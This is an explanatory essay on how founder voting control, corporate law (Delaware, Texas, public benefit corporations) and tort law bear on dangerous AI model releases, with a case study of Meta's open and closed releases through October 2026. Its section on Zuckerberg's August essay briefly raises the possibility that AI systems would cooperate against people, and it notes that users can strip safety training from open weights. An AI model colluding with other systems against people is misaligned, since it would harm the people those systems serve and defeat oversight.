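Investors can earn a normal return on a company even if its voting structure lowers its value, because buyers who expect a founder to waste money pay less for the shares at the start. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) found this pattern among 2,622 American IPOs from 1990 to 1998. The 253 dual-class companies sold at lower prices relative to their earnings, but their later returns were not abnormally low.

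Ritter calculates average three-year returns for IPOs from 1980 to 2024, measured from the closing price on the first day of trading.

| Type of company | Number of IPOs | Three-year return | Difference from the market | Difference from similar companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
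| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

Dual-class technology companies did much better than other new listings, so it is hard to argue that their investors were generally worse off for buying them. The figures are simple averages, though, which a few very successful companies can raise considerably. They also stop at three years, before the point at which Cremers and colleagues found a valuation discount.

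Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied companies in a broad American index from 2001 to 2017 and found that founding families held the high-vote stock at 89% of those with dual-class shares. Outside shareholders in these family companies earned about 2.5 percentage points more a year than shareholders in single-class companies without a controlling family. The researchers interpret the extra return as compensation for the risk that a family will exploit outside shareholders, but it could also come from the founders' skill.

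### How long chief executives stay

If founders use extra votes to entrench themselves, the clearest prediction is that they will keep their jobs longer. Adams and Ferreira tested this on American companies that listed between 2000 and 2025, including 466 with dual-class shares. They estimated how long the chief executive at the time of an IPO would stay in the job over the next ten years, allowing for those who had not yet left.

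Chief executives stayed an estimated 6.24 years at dual-class companies and 6.53 years at single-class ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among founders who were chief executive, the gap between the two types of company was only seven weeks. These founders stayed 1.12 years longer than other chief executives, and did so under both voting structures.

Some simpler comparisons in the same paper show the opposite pattern. Among companies still in the sample seven years after their IPO, 75% of founders at dual-class companies remained chief executive, compared with 67% at single-class companies. This comparison leaves out companies that had failed, been acquired or listed recently, so the main estimate deserves more weight.

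Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) found a compatible result when they compared 79 dual-class companies backed by venture capital with two matched single-class companies each. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after the IPO at dual-class companies and 4.4 years at single-class companies. The difference came from acquisitions, since 32% of the single-class companies were acquired but only 16% of the dual-class companies were. Chief executives resigned or were replaced by their boards at nearly the same annual rate in both groups (7.0% and 7.6%). Turnover also did not vary with the chief executive's own voting power.

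These averages may not apply well to founders with as much control as Zuckerberg or Musk. Adams and Ferreira's data include only 21 founders confirmed as still running a dual-class company eleven years after its IPO. SpaceX's rule that only Class B holders can remove Musk also goes further than ordinary dual-class voting. A founder can use a voting majority without being chief executive, as Alphabet's founders show. Still, the evidence counts against assuming that extra votes normally keep a failing chief executive in office.

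### Why cause is hard to establish

When investors are eager to buy into a company, it can sell its shares at a high price and its founder can insist on extra votes. The extra votes would then seem to raise the company's value even if they had no effect. Cremers and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the early premium they found.

Selection can also bias results against dual-class companies. In the 1990s, many of these companies were family or media businesses, while the recent ones are mostly led by technology founders. A discount in the first group and a premium in the second may reflect these differences more than any effect of unequal voting rights. Researchers can reduce the problem by matching companies on size and industry, but they cannot match them on founder talent or investor demand for the stock.

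Aggarwal and colleagues used the spread of cloud computing after 2006 to study how founders' bargaining power affects their control of companies. Cloud computing reduced the money that software companies needed to raise, which strengthened their founders' position in negotiations. These companies became markedly more likely to go public under founder control. The result helps explain how founders obtain extra votes, but not how they use them.

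Pre-war Belgium offers something closer to an experiment. Dual-class companies made up half of the Brussels market's value in 1930. During that decade the stock exchange tried to shame them by printing asterisks beside their names, and parliament abolished the structure in 1934. Moortgat and colleagues (2025) found that shares in companies that had adopted unequal votes late, mostly after listing, fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose on abolition. Shares in companies that had been dual-class from the start did not react to the asterisks and fell slightly on abolition.

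This pattern fits the idea that unequal votes are more harmful when a company adopts them late. But all the companies faced the same events at the same time, and Adams and Ferreira note that the analysis does not account for share prices moving together. The results are therefore less certain than they would be if the same number of share prices had moved independently.

### From shareholders' losses to public harm

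Almost all of these studies measure effects on shareholders. None of their measures would include a hospital's losses from a cyberattack unless those losses also hurt the AI developer's finances. The studies focus on the costs of managers' self-interest, as corporate law and governance usually do, according to *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024).

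Suppose that publishing a model would add $5 billion to a company's value but cause $20 billion of harm to people outside it. Shareholders with equal votes would together gain $5 billion, and a founder who owns 13% of the company would gain $650 million, so both would have a financial reason to approve. The founder would refuse only if avoiding the harm was personally worth more than $650 million, while the shareholders as a group would have to give up the full $5 billion to refuse.

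Equal votes could therefore raise a company's value and make its releases more dangerous. They could also make releases less dangerous, since a founder might accept a large loss to the company to publish a model that ordinary investors would have kept closed. Investors who own shares across the whole market have some reason to oppose dangerous releases, because some of the harm would fall on their other companies.

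Outside investors may be no more cautious than founders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder may pursue a fanciful vision at excessive risk to the company, but adds that hedge funds also have strong incentives to take high risks. In a Bloomberg interview that Adams and Ferreira quote, one SpaceX investor expressed a willingness to overpay just to be part of the company. Such shareholders may want the founder to take risks.

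A few studies look more directly at how controllers behave. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) examined 142 established American companies that switched from equal to unequal voting rights between 1978 and 1998. Where insiders then sold a significant part of their stock, the companies invested more, and their earnings, which had been unusually stable, became about as volatile as was normal for their industry. The founders and families had apparently been too cautious while so much of their wealth was in the company. The change was probably good for shareholders, but if a company's product is dangerous, the same loss of caution could hurt other people.

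Evidence on disclosure is mixed. Dayani (2026) found that dual-class companies issue more voluntary earnings forecasts, especially when they have bad news. But Boubaker and colleagues (2014) found that share prices of French companies contained less information about the company and its industry when the gap between controlling shareholders' voting power and their economic stake was wider. Bebchuk and Kastiel cite this as a sign that controllers hold information back. How open a company is about earnings is a poor guide to whether an AI developer would disclose that its model can help build weapons.

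Records of workplace injuries, pollution, product recalls and regulatory fines would be more direct evidence on the question, because many of the people harmed by these failures own no shares. Adams and Ferreira write that few papers go beyond valuation, and those they discuss mostly concern boards, debt, financial reporting and shareholder activism. They cite Pacces (2023), who argues that visionary controllers could help with problems such as global warming, but they leave open whether such people would make these problems better or worse.

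A useful study would follow safety records at companies whose voting structure changed while their business stayed much the same. Its findings would still apply imperfectly to open-weight models, because a factory with a poor safety record tends to have many small accidents that researchers can count and managers can learn from, while a single model release could cause rare but severe harm that nobody can reverse.

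Averages might also miss the main effect of founder control. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) found that chief executives have more influence on their companies' performance when they hold more power, particularly if they are founders. If the same is true of safety, founder-controlled companies could include both the most careful developers and the most reckless ones, and the average would look unremarkable.

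## What corporate law asks of a founder who controls a release

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still sue. Suppose a founder owns 13% of a Delaware company, holds 60% of its votes and serves as its chairman and chief executive. The company's safety team warns in writing that a new model can build working cyberattack tools, and recommends keeping the weights private. The founder publishes the weights anyway, with the board's approval. Months later, criminals use a modified copy of the model to shut down a chain of hospitals. The company loses customers and pays settlements, and its value falls by $10 billion.

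As outsiders, the hospitals have no claim for breach of fiduciary duty. Shareholders may have one, but they normally have to sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. They must first ask the board to act or give specific reasons to doubt the impartiality of at least half of its members.

### Carelessness and the business judgment rule

The simplest complaint is that the release was careless. A court would begin with the business judgment rule, the presumption that directors without a conflict of interest decided properly. Directors must gather the important information reasonably available to them before they decide, but under this rule only gross negligence counts as a failure of care, as Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook explained in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026).

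Delaware judges look mainly at how directors reached a decision, and rarely at whether it was wise. If the board read the safety team's warning, questioned both sides and approved the release because it expected open weights to attract developers, shareholders who sued would almost certainly lose. The written warning would even help the directors by showing that they knew the risks. The shareholders would have a better case if the founder had hidden the warning, or if the board had approved the release without asking for any safety results.

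A Delaware company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, including gross negligence, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. The legislature allowed this after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the state supreme court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company too hastily.

The founder has less protection than the other directors, because the founder is also an officer and the controlling shareholder. A charter cannot excuse officers from damages in a derivative suit. Laster (2024) writes in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Court of Chancery opinion about Meta, that a charter cannot excuse controlling shareholders as such either.

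Laster, the judge in that case, also explained that a controlling shareholder's duties depend on how they use their control. A founder who takes over the board's work has a director's duties. A founder who only votes shares, for example to replace directors who oppose a release, must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. A founder who read the warning, had reasons to disagree with it and expected the company to profit would have a good defense under either standard.

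### When the founder has a conflict of interest

Under the strictest test, entire fairness, defendants must prove that both the price and the process were fair to the company and its shareholders. Cases under this test often survive motions to dismiss, which makes them expensive to defend and more likely to reach trial, according to the Delaware Supreme Court in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026).

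Shareholders must show a conflict of interest to get this test. Suppose the founder separately owns a robotics company that will save $2 billion in license fees by using the published model. Delaware's statute covers any act that gives a controlling shareholder "a financial or other benefit" that shareholders generally do not receive. The savings would probably qualify, although the founder could reply that rival robotics companies got the same model for free.

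A founder who publishes a model only because they believe in openness is harder to challenge. Bebchuk and Kastiel would count the founder's satisfaction as a private benefit, and the words "other benefit" could support that argument. But a judge would probably want a more concrete benefit, because most chief executives believe in their own strategies and a looser test would turn many ordinary decisions into conflicts of interest.

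Even a clear conflict of interest no longer guarantees that a court will examine whether the release was fair. In its 2024 *Match* decision, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a controlling shareholder who wanted the protection of the business judgment rule needed approval from both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders. The legislature overrode that decision in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, which made either approval enough for most transactions.

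| Who approved the transaction | Under *Match* (2024) | Under SB 21 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither group | The controller must prove it was fair | The controller avoids liability only if it was fair |
| Independent committee only | Shareholders must prove it was unfair | Shareholders cannot win damages or a court order |
| Other shareholders only | Shareholders must prove it was unfair | Shareholders cannot win damages or a court order |
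| Both groups | The business judgment rule applies | Shareholders cannot win damages or a court order |

A controller who wants to take a company private still needs both approvals.

The committee needs only two directors. It must have the power to reject the transaction, know the important facts, and act in good faith and without gross negligence. At a listed company, the law presumes that a director is disinterested if the board has found that person independent under stock exchange rules. Shareholders can try to rebut the presumption, but not merely by showing that someone with a stake in the deal chose the director. Two directors whom the founder put on the board could therefore end the shareholders' claim by approving the release that helps the robotics company.

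Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of the power company Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 six weeks after it became law. He was suing over Clearway's $117 million purchase of part of an Idaho wind project from the company's majority owner. He argued that SB 21 took away powers that Delaware's constitution guarantees to the Court of Chancery, and that it could not apply to deals made before it passed.

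The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in February 2026. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears these claims and still decides whether a committee or shareholder vote met the conditions. The legislature had changed the rules for judging the claims, which it had the power to do.

SB 21 also limited shareholders' demands for company records, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026). This could matter as much as the new rules on conflicts, because shareholders may need internal records to learn that a safety team objected. In *Drakes Landing*, Cook faulted the plaintiffs for suing without asking for records first.

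### The duty to monitor

Directors must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the company, which lawyers call the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. Shareholders can argue that the board had no system for learning about a serious problem, or that it ignored the warnings it received. Either way, according to Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019), they must prove bad faith by showing that the directors knew they were not doing their jobs or disregarded clear red flags.

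Few of these claims succeed, but one that survived a motion to dismiss concerned a dangerous product. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after a listeria outbreak in its ice cream. The outbreak killed three people and led the company to recall all its products (Atkins and Lockwood, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). According to the complaint, the directors had never received reports on food safety, and none of the minutes the shareholder cited suggested they had discussed it (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Board Oversight Why Directors Must Care About Caremark*, 2019).

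The directors replied that Blue Bell complied with food regulations and that managers regularly told the board about operations. The Delaware Supreme Court found neither point sufficient. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that nominal compliance did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. According to JD Supra, the board also could not leave managers to decide whether to mention food safety, because the issue was "mission critical" for a company that made only food.

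An AI developer's board would be in a similar position if managers could choose whether to tell it about dangerous test results. Directors could protect themselves by requiring managers to report those results before each release, and by discussing them and recording the discussion in the minutes. The law requires directors to try to set up a reasonable system, but they are not liable just because it fails.

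In the hospital example, the safety team's warning reached the board, so the reporting system worked. Shareholders could argue that the directors ignored a red flag, but directors who considered the warning and disagreed with it did not ignore it. The directors most at risk of liability would be those who never heard about the objection because nobody had to tell them. The duty can therefore bring a safety team's concerns to the board, but it gives the team no authority to stop the release.

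The duty of oversight may not cover a lawful release. *Marchand* concerned a company's compliance with food-safety law, and Delaware judges have been much less willing to hold directors liable for failing to foresee ordinary business losses. If no law required the AI company to test or withhold its model, the directors would argue that they had merely misjudged a business risk.

Officers, like directors, have oversight duties, as Laster noted in *McRitchie*. The founder, as chief executive, could therefore face a claim for ignoring or hiding a warning even if the other directors knew nothing about it.

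### Harm to shareholders' other investments

Much of the damage in the hospital example falls on people outside the company. In 2022 James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to use fiduciary duty to make directors consider such harm. He pointed out that most of Meta's public shareholders were institutions with diversified portfolios, which lose value when one company profits at the expense of the wider economy. He argued that the directors should manage Meta for these investors rather than maximize the value of Meta alone.

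McRitchie cited press reports on Meta's internal research, which found that heavier Instagram use worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. He also contrasted the $5 billion Meta described as safety spending with the $44 billion it spent buying back its own shares in 2021. He argued that Zuckerberg and the other directors had a conflict of interest because they held so much Meta stock, and should therefore have to prove that their decisions were entirely fair.

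If McRitchie had won, shareholders in the hospital example could have claimed their losses on hospital and insurance stocks as harm. The directors' own stock, which normally aligns their interests with those of the company's shareholders, would have been treated as a conflict of interest.

Laster dismissed the suit in April 2024. He found that Delaware law had always held that directors owe their duties to shareholders in their own company, and that his court could not change this. He also doubted that the change would help the public. For instance, an investor with shares in every AI developer might profit if the developers competed less and raised their prices.

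Laster argued more broadly that state corporate law is the wrong tool for preventing harm to outsiders. Companies can choose where to incorporate, so those that disliked strict duties to the public could leave Delaware. Regulation and taxes apply to a company wherever it is incorporated. He drew on the writing of Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who had argued for stronger regulation instead of new duties for directors.

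Strine has become more sympathetic to changing corporate law since he left the bench. By 2021 he was arguing that corporations use their power to weaken the laws meant to restrain them, as Laster acknowledged in a footnote. This is a strong argument against the claim that regulation alone can restrain corporations. It does not show that McRitchie's version of fiduciary duty would work, and Strine himself called for wider use of public benefit corporations.

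Under *McRitchie*, directors do not breach their duties by approving a lawful release that harms outsiders far more than it benefits the company, unless that harm eventually costs the company more than it gained. Directors may take such harm into account. Laster warned that a company whose actions make it a pariah will not create lasting value for its shareholders.

A founder who wants to withhold a profitable model must be able to explain how doing so serves the company. At an ordinary corporation, protecting the public can't be the ultimate goal, but the founder could cite the risk of lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. The business judgment rule would usually protect that decision. In practice, corporate law gives cautious and reckless founders about the same freedom, provided that each can give such an explanation.

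Laster also described a way for companies to accept stricter limits voluntarily. A charter can narrow a company's purpose or its directors' powers, and a court can declare acts outside those limits void. For example, a charter could forbid publishing the weights of models that fail a specified safety test. But a founder with a majority of the votes could block such a rule, and declaring a release void would not stop existing copies from working.

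### Moving to Texas or Nevada

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. Texas law therefore governs the duties of its directors, officers and controlling shareholder. The prospect of more companies leaving Delaware, known as "DExit", helped produce SB 21. An Insurance Journal headline, *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State's Business Law* (2026), credits Musk with the change. *Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues) describes the ruling in *Rutledge* as part of an effort to protect Delaware's pro-business reputation.

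Texas Senate Bill 29, passed in 2025, wrote a strong business judgment rule into statute for listed companies. Shareholders who sue must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers, and gross negligence is not enough. Nevada similarly makes directors and officers liable for damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of the law.

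Texas also lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they bring a derivative suit. Delaware sets no minimum for ordinary corporations, so someone with a single share can sue. SpaceX already requires 3% ownership for most shareholder proposals. If it set the same minimum for derivative suits, hardly any outside investor could sue alone.

Shareholders may also struggle to find out what happened inside a Texas company. The 2025 law generally excludes emails and text messages from the records they can demand, unless the messages themselves carry out a corporate action. If a safety team objected only by email, shareholders might find little record of the objection before they sue.

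In the hospital example, moving to Texas might not change the result, since the shareholders would probably lose in Delaware too. The move would matter more if the board had been grossly negligent or the founder had hidden the safety team's warning. Delaware shareholders have their best chance in those cases, and Texas law makes them harder to win or even to discover.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

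Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The directors in the hospital example would therefore have to consider the hospitals for their own sake, not just because an attack might hurt the company's reputation.

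But the hospitals could not enforce this duty. Under the statute, neither the stated benefit nor the company's effect on members of the public gives directors a duty to them. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth of stock if that is less.

Shareholders of a private PBC worth $500 billion would need $10 billion of stock to sue, but only $2 million once the company listed its shares. Going public would make the duty much easier to enforce, but it would also bring in investors who may care more about profit than about the company's public purpose.

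Shareholders who meet the minimum must then overcome a legal protection for directors. A director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed, free of conflicts and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that before July 2026 no Delaware court had directly addressed how this protection works.

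*Drakes Landing* changed this. MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, was about to break its loan terms because it was short of cash. Two of its lenders offered a rescue that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to 85% and let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Holders of more than half the stock demanded a vote, and the chief executive recommended one, but a committee of three directors approved the deal without one.

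Cook dismissed the shareholders' suit. The shareholders had accepted that the committee was free of conflicts, and he ruled that they had to allege specific facts showing that it was uninformed or that its decision was indefensible. They complained that the committee had not searched thoroughly enough for better offers, but that complaint concerned only their financial interests. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) explains that Cook suggested plaintiffs might need to show an unreasonable failure to learn about all three interests.

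If later judges adopt that suggestion, a board that studied the profits from a release but ignored the hospitals might still be safe, because it would have been uninformed about only part of what it had to balance. That would make the balancing duty very weak. But Cook did not need the suggestion to decide the case, and the shareholders had made unusually damaging concessions. A suit that began with internal records and alleged that directors had never considered public safety would be a better test of the duty.

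The statute does not specify a remedy. The charter of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can excuse directors from damages for carelessness. Unless the charter says otherwise, a failure to balance competing interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose if there was no conflict of interest. Shareholders would therefore mostly seek a court order, such as one pausing a release until the board had considered the risks. They would need the order before publication, and they might not know about the release in time. The statute requires a PBC to report to shareholders on its public benefit only once every two years.

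The founder could still be liable as a controlling shareholder. The public benefit corporation (PBC) statute protects directors' decisions, but Gibson Dunn notes that this protection does not settle claims about a controller's own conduct. A founder who threatened to remove directors unless they approved a release might face a claim even if the directors faced none. No court has decided how the balancing duty would affect such a claim.

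PBC status is more useful to a founder who wants to be cautious. The founder can withhold a profitable model to protect the public and give that as the reason. PBC status makes the most difference when the company is for sale. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who decide to sell control must seek the best price for shareholders, under the 1986 case *Revlon*. Cook held that PBC directors do not have this single goal. They could turn down the highest bidder because it planned to publish the company's most dangerous models, and accept a lower bid from a buyer that would keep them closed.

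A controlling founder can also end the company's PBC status. Until 2020, Delaware required a supermajority of shareholders to approve the change. Now, unless the charter sets a higher bar, a founder with most of the votes needs only the board's cooperation to turn the company into an ordinary corporation.

### What tort law and regulators can reach

Corporate law becomes much stricter if the release is illegal. Laster wrote in *McRitchie* that directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly making it break the law for profit, even if the profit exceeds the fine. If a statute banned publishing models that fail a safety test, a founder who knowingly published one could not rely on the business judgment rule. The charter would not excuse the founder or the directors who knowingly went along. New AI statutes could therefore make fiduciary duty a stronger check on releases without any change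 to corporate law.

The hospitals could also sue the company for negligence, even if they own no shares. They would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that publishing the weights was unreasonable and that the release caused their losses. The safety team's warning helped the directors against their shareholders, but it would hurt the company here because it would show that the harm was foreseeable.

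Causation would probably be the hardest part of the hospitals' claim. The company could argue that the criminals were responsible for their own attack, that someone else had removed the model's safeguards, or that another open model would have worked just as well. The hospitals might not be able to prove which model the criminals used. Courts have little experience with negligence claims over open weights, so the outcome is hard to predict.

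If a negligence suit succeeded, the company would normally pay. The founder would lose money as the share price fell, but being a shareholder does not make someone liable for a company's debts. However, someone who personally takes part in a wrongful act can be liable for it, even when acting for a company. The hospitals could try this argument against a founder who personally ordered the release, but would still have to prove that the release was wrongful.

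Regulators can act without owning stock or persuading a board to sue. If the company had promised customers or investors that it never published models over its safety team's objections, consumer-protection or securities authorities could act on the false promise even if the release was legal. State attorneys general have further powers over charities, which matter when a nonprofit controls the developer. But unless the law requires notice or approval before a release, regulators may learn about a dangerous model only after anyone can download it.

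## Meta's open and closed releases under one controlling founder

Mark Zuckerberg has held a majority of Meta's votes for as long as the company has built large language models. In that time Meta has limited one model to researchers, given several away, kept its strongest one closed and then published a slightly older one. A change of control therefore can't explain these changes in policy.

| Date | Model | Who could get it | Who announced it |
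| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Researchers approved by Meta | Meta's researchers and Zuckerberg |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone, with licence limits for the largest companies | Zuckerberg, with Microsoft as a partner |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | Anyone, on similar terms | Zuckerberg |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Users of Meta's services | Meta and Zuckerberg |
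| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone | Meta and Zuckerberg |
| October 12, 2026 | Muse Wonder | Users of Meta's services | Meta |
| October 15, 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone, with limits on commercial use | Meta Superintelligence Labs |

### From LLaMA to Llama 3.1

Meta gave LLaMA only to approved researchers because it wanted outsiders to study the model but feared misuse. After the model leaked, the company kept that policy and defended it as a balance between responsibility and openness. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg in June 2023 to ask how Meta had assessed the risks before sharing the model.

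Meta published its next model, Llama 2, a month after the senators' letter and let most businesses use it commercially, rather than guarding it more closely after the leak. Zuckerberg's stated reasons were that more developers could build on an open model and that more people could find and fix its faults.

Zuckerberg made a fuller case for open source in July 2024, when Meta released the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In an essay that month, quoted in Fortune (2025), he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" and argued that it would spread the benefits of AI, keep power from concentrating in a few companies and make the technology safer.

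The 2024 essay also gave commercial reasons. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away. Zuckerberg did not want Meta to depend on a rival's closed AI system the way its apps depend on Apple's phones. Any chief executive could have put these ordinary business reasons to a board.

None of the three announcements named the person who approved the release or mentioned a board vote. Zuckerberg could have stopped all three, and he publicly argued for openness, so he almost certainly supported them. But it is unclear whether he overruled anyone, or whether Meta's managers would have chosen differently without him.

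### Growing caution and a closed Muse Spark

Zuckerberg never promised to publish every model. According to Fortune, he said on a 2024 podcast that open-sourcing might become unsafe if AI capabilities changed significantly. In a July 2025 open letter about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), he warned that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", The Decoder reports.

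Meta also had commercial reasons to become more protective by then. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), the Llama models had met a middling reaction from users and in independent rankings. The Decoder reported that Meta was offering some AI researchers signing bonuses of up to several hundred million dollars to join its new superintelligence team. Having paid so much to catch up, Meta had reason not to give the results to its rivals.

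Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes it as a reasoning model that can use tools and coordinate several agents. Meta kept the weights private, but Zuckerberg wrote on Threads, Meta's social network, that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for deploying the model in its assistant, Meta AI. That judgment covered only a model running on Meta's own servers.

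In May, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and the head of the lab, said that safety checks had made Muse Spark "not suitable for open sourcing". This reason was much more specific than the general caution Zuckerberg expressed in 2025. Because Wang's job includes approving releases, his statement is the closest thing to a public record of how Meta decided.

### The case for openness in August 2026

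Zuckerberg returned to the subject on August 10, 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words. He argues that no single AI system could serve everyone because people's values conflict. In his view, a dominant system, or a small group that controlled it, would have to favor some people over others. He concludes that the safest course is to give everyone powerful AI, so that people and institutions restrain one another.

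He illustrates this with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win in court even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, the courts would become fairer. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the tool, it would help them all find and fix weaknesses.

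The analogy is weaker for biological weapons, because a lawyer can answer an opposing lawyer, but a person with a capable AI model cannot use it to undo an infection. Zuckerberg admits that there are few precedents for judging this risk. He proposes controlling physical materials and developing cures faster, and says that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples start to appear. Changing strategy at that point would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

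The newsletter Platformer criticizes Zuckerberg for treating AI safety as a matter of who holds power, when the more pressing problem may be whether anyone can control the systems. Zuckerberg discusses loss of control in the essay, but argues that many competing AI systems would check each other. This assumes that the systems would not fail in the same way or cooperate against people.

Zuckerberg's argument for wide access does not by itself require open weights, because free or cheap hosted models would also give everyone access to AI. Much of the essay describes such services. Open weights also let people keep using a model even if Meta wants them to stop. Zuckerberg defends open weights separately, as a way to prevent centralization and help the United States lead in open models.

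Zuckerberg announced with the essay that Meta was publishing the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, and promised a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), these were the largest American open-source models.

Meta trained Glimmer by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. Glimmer therefore probably has some of the abilities of a model that Wang had called unsuitable for open release. It is not necessarily as dangerous, since a small model may learn to write good code without learning to plan a cyberattack.

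Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta was also trying to regain momentum against OpenAI and Anthropic and to reassure investors. But the business case had changed since 2024. Zuckerberg now planned to charge heavy users through an auction for computing power, so Meta had more to lose by giving away its best model. An older or smaller open model could still attract developers and cost Meta fewer sales.

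### Outside review

In his essay, Zuckerberg is much less open to letting outsiders delay a release. He warns that delaying American models by even a month could help foreign rivals. He would rather give the government versions of new models still in training, and engineers to help it repair critical systems, than have it review each finished model on a fixed schedule.

Early access could be more useful than a last-minute review because officials would have longer to find and repair weaknesses, but it would not let them stop a release. According to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026), the White House had urged Meta in June to join a voluntary review program that already covered OpenAI, Google and others. The essay does not mention that program.

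In September, Zuckerberg distanced Meta from calls for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, saying that each company was responsible for making its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). If each company is responsible for its own safety, Meta's internal checks matter more.

### The October releases

Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2 and would not say whether it would publish the weights. On October 12 it launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models yet. Meta's shares rose about 4% that afternoon, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

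Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta again said nothing about the weights on launch day. The company later made clear that it wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang cited security and performance to explain the company's approach.

The promised open model, Muse Spark Open, arrived on October 15, three days after Muse Wonder. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that two high-end Mac desktops can run it. Someone with those, or with a few thousand dollars' worth of rented servers, no longer needs Meta's permission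 to use it.

Zuckerberg wrote in August that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta offers Muse Wonder to the public, so it is not quite doing that. But only Meta can set the model's price, change its behavior or turn it off, and open weights are supposed to prevent this kind of central control.

### What changed between May and October

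Muse Spark Open is a later version of the model that Wang discussed in May, so the October release does not directly contradict him. Meta also gave it extra safety training because the weights would be public. In its announcement, the company reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured and said the model met its release thresholds.

People with the weights can often undo such training, so the most relevant test would measure what the model can do after a skilled user has tried to remove its safeguards. Meta's announcement does not report such a test, and it refers readers to a separate document, the model card, for detailed results.

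Meta had not published its full evaluation report when it released the weights. It said only that the report would be "available soon". People could therefore download the weights before outside experts had seen the full evidence.

Competition may also explain the release. By mid-October Meta had two newer releases, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, so publishing version 1.2 gave up less of a competitive advantage than publishing its only frontier model would have in May. The release may also have added less risk by then if other developers had published similarly capable models in the meantime. Neither explanation rules out the safety training as a reason.

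Meta could largely settle the matter by publishing the test results that made Muse Spark unsuitable in May alongside Muse Spark Open's results on the same tests. Wang's explanation would look strong if the new model passed because its safeguards survived attempts to remove them. If the two models had similar results, commercial reasons or a change in Meta's standards would be more likely.

### Who approves a release under Meta's rules

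A safety framework is a developer's own rules for which safeguards a model needs before release, based on its measured dangers. According to a summary of Meta (2025), version 1.1 of Meta's framework, from February 2025, set out how the company would model threats and assess risks to decide who could use a model and whether to develop it further. The framework left approval to a leadership team but did not name its members.

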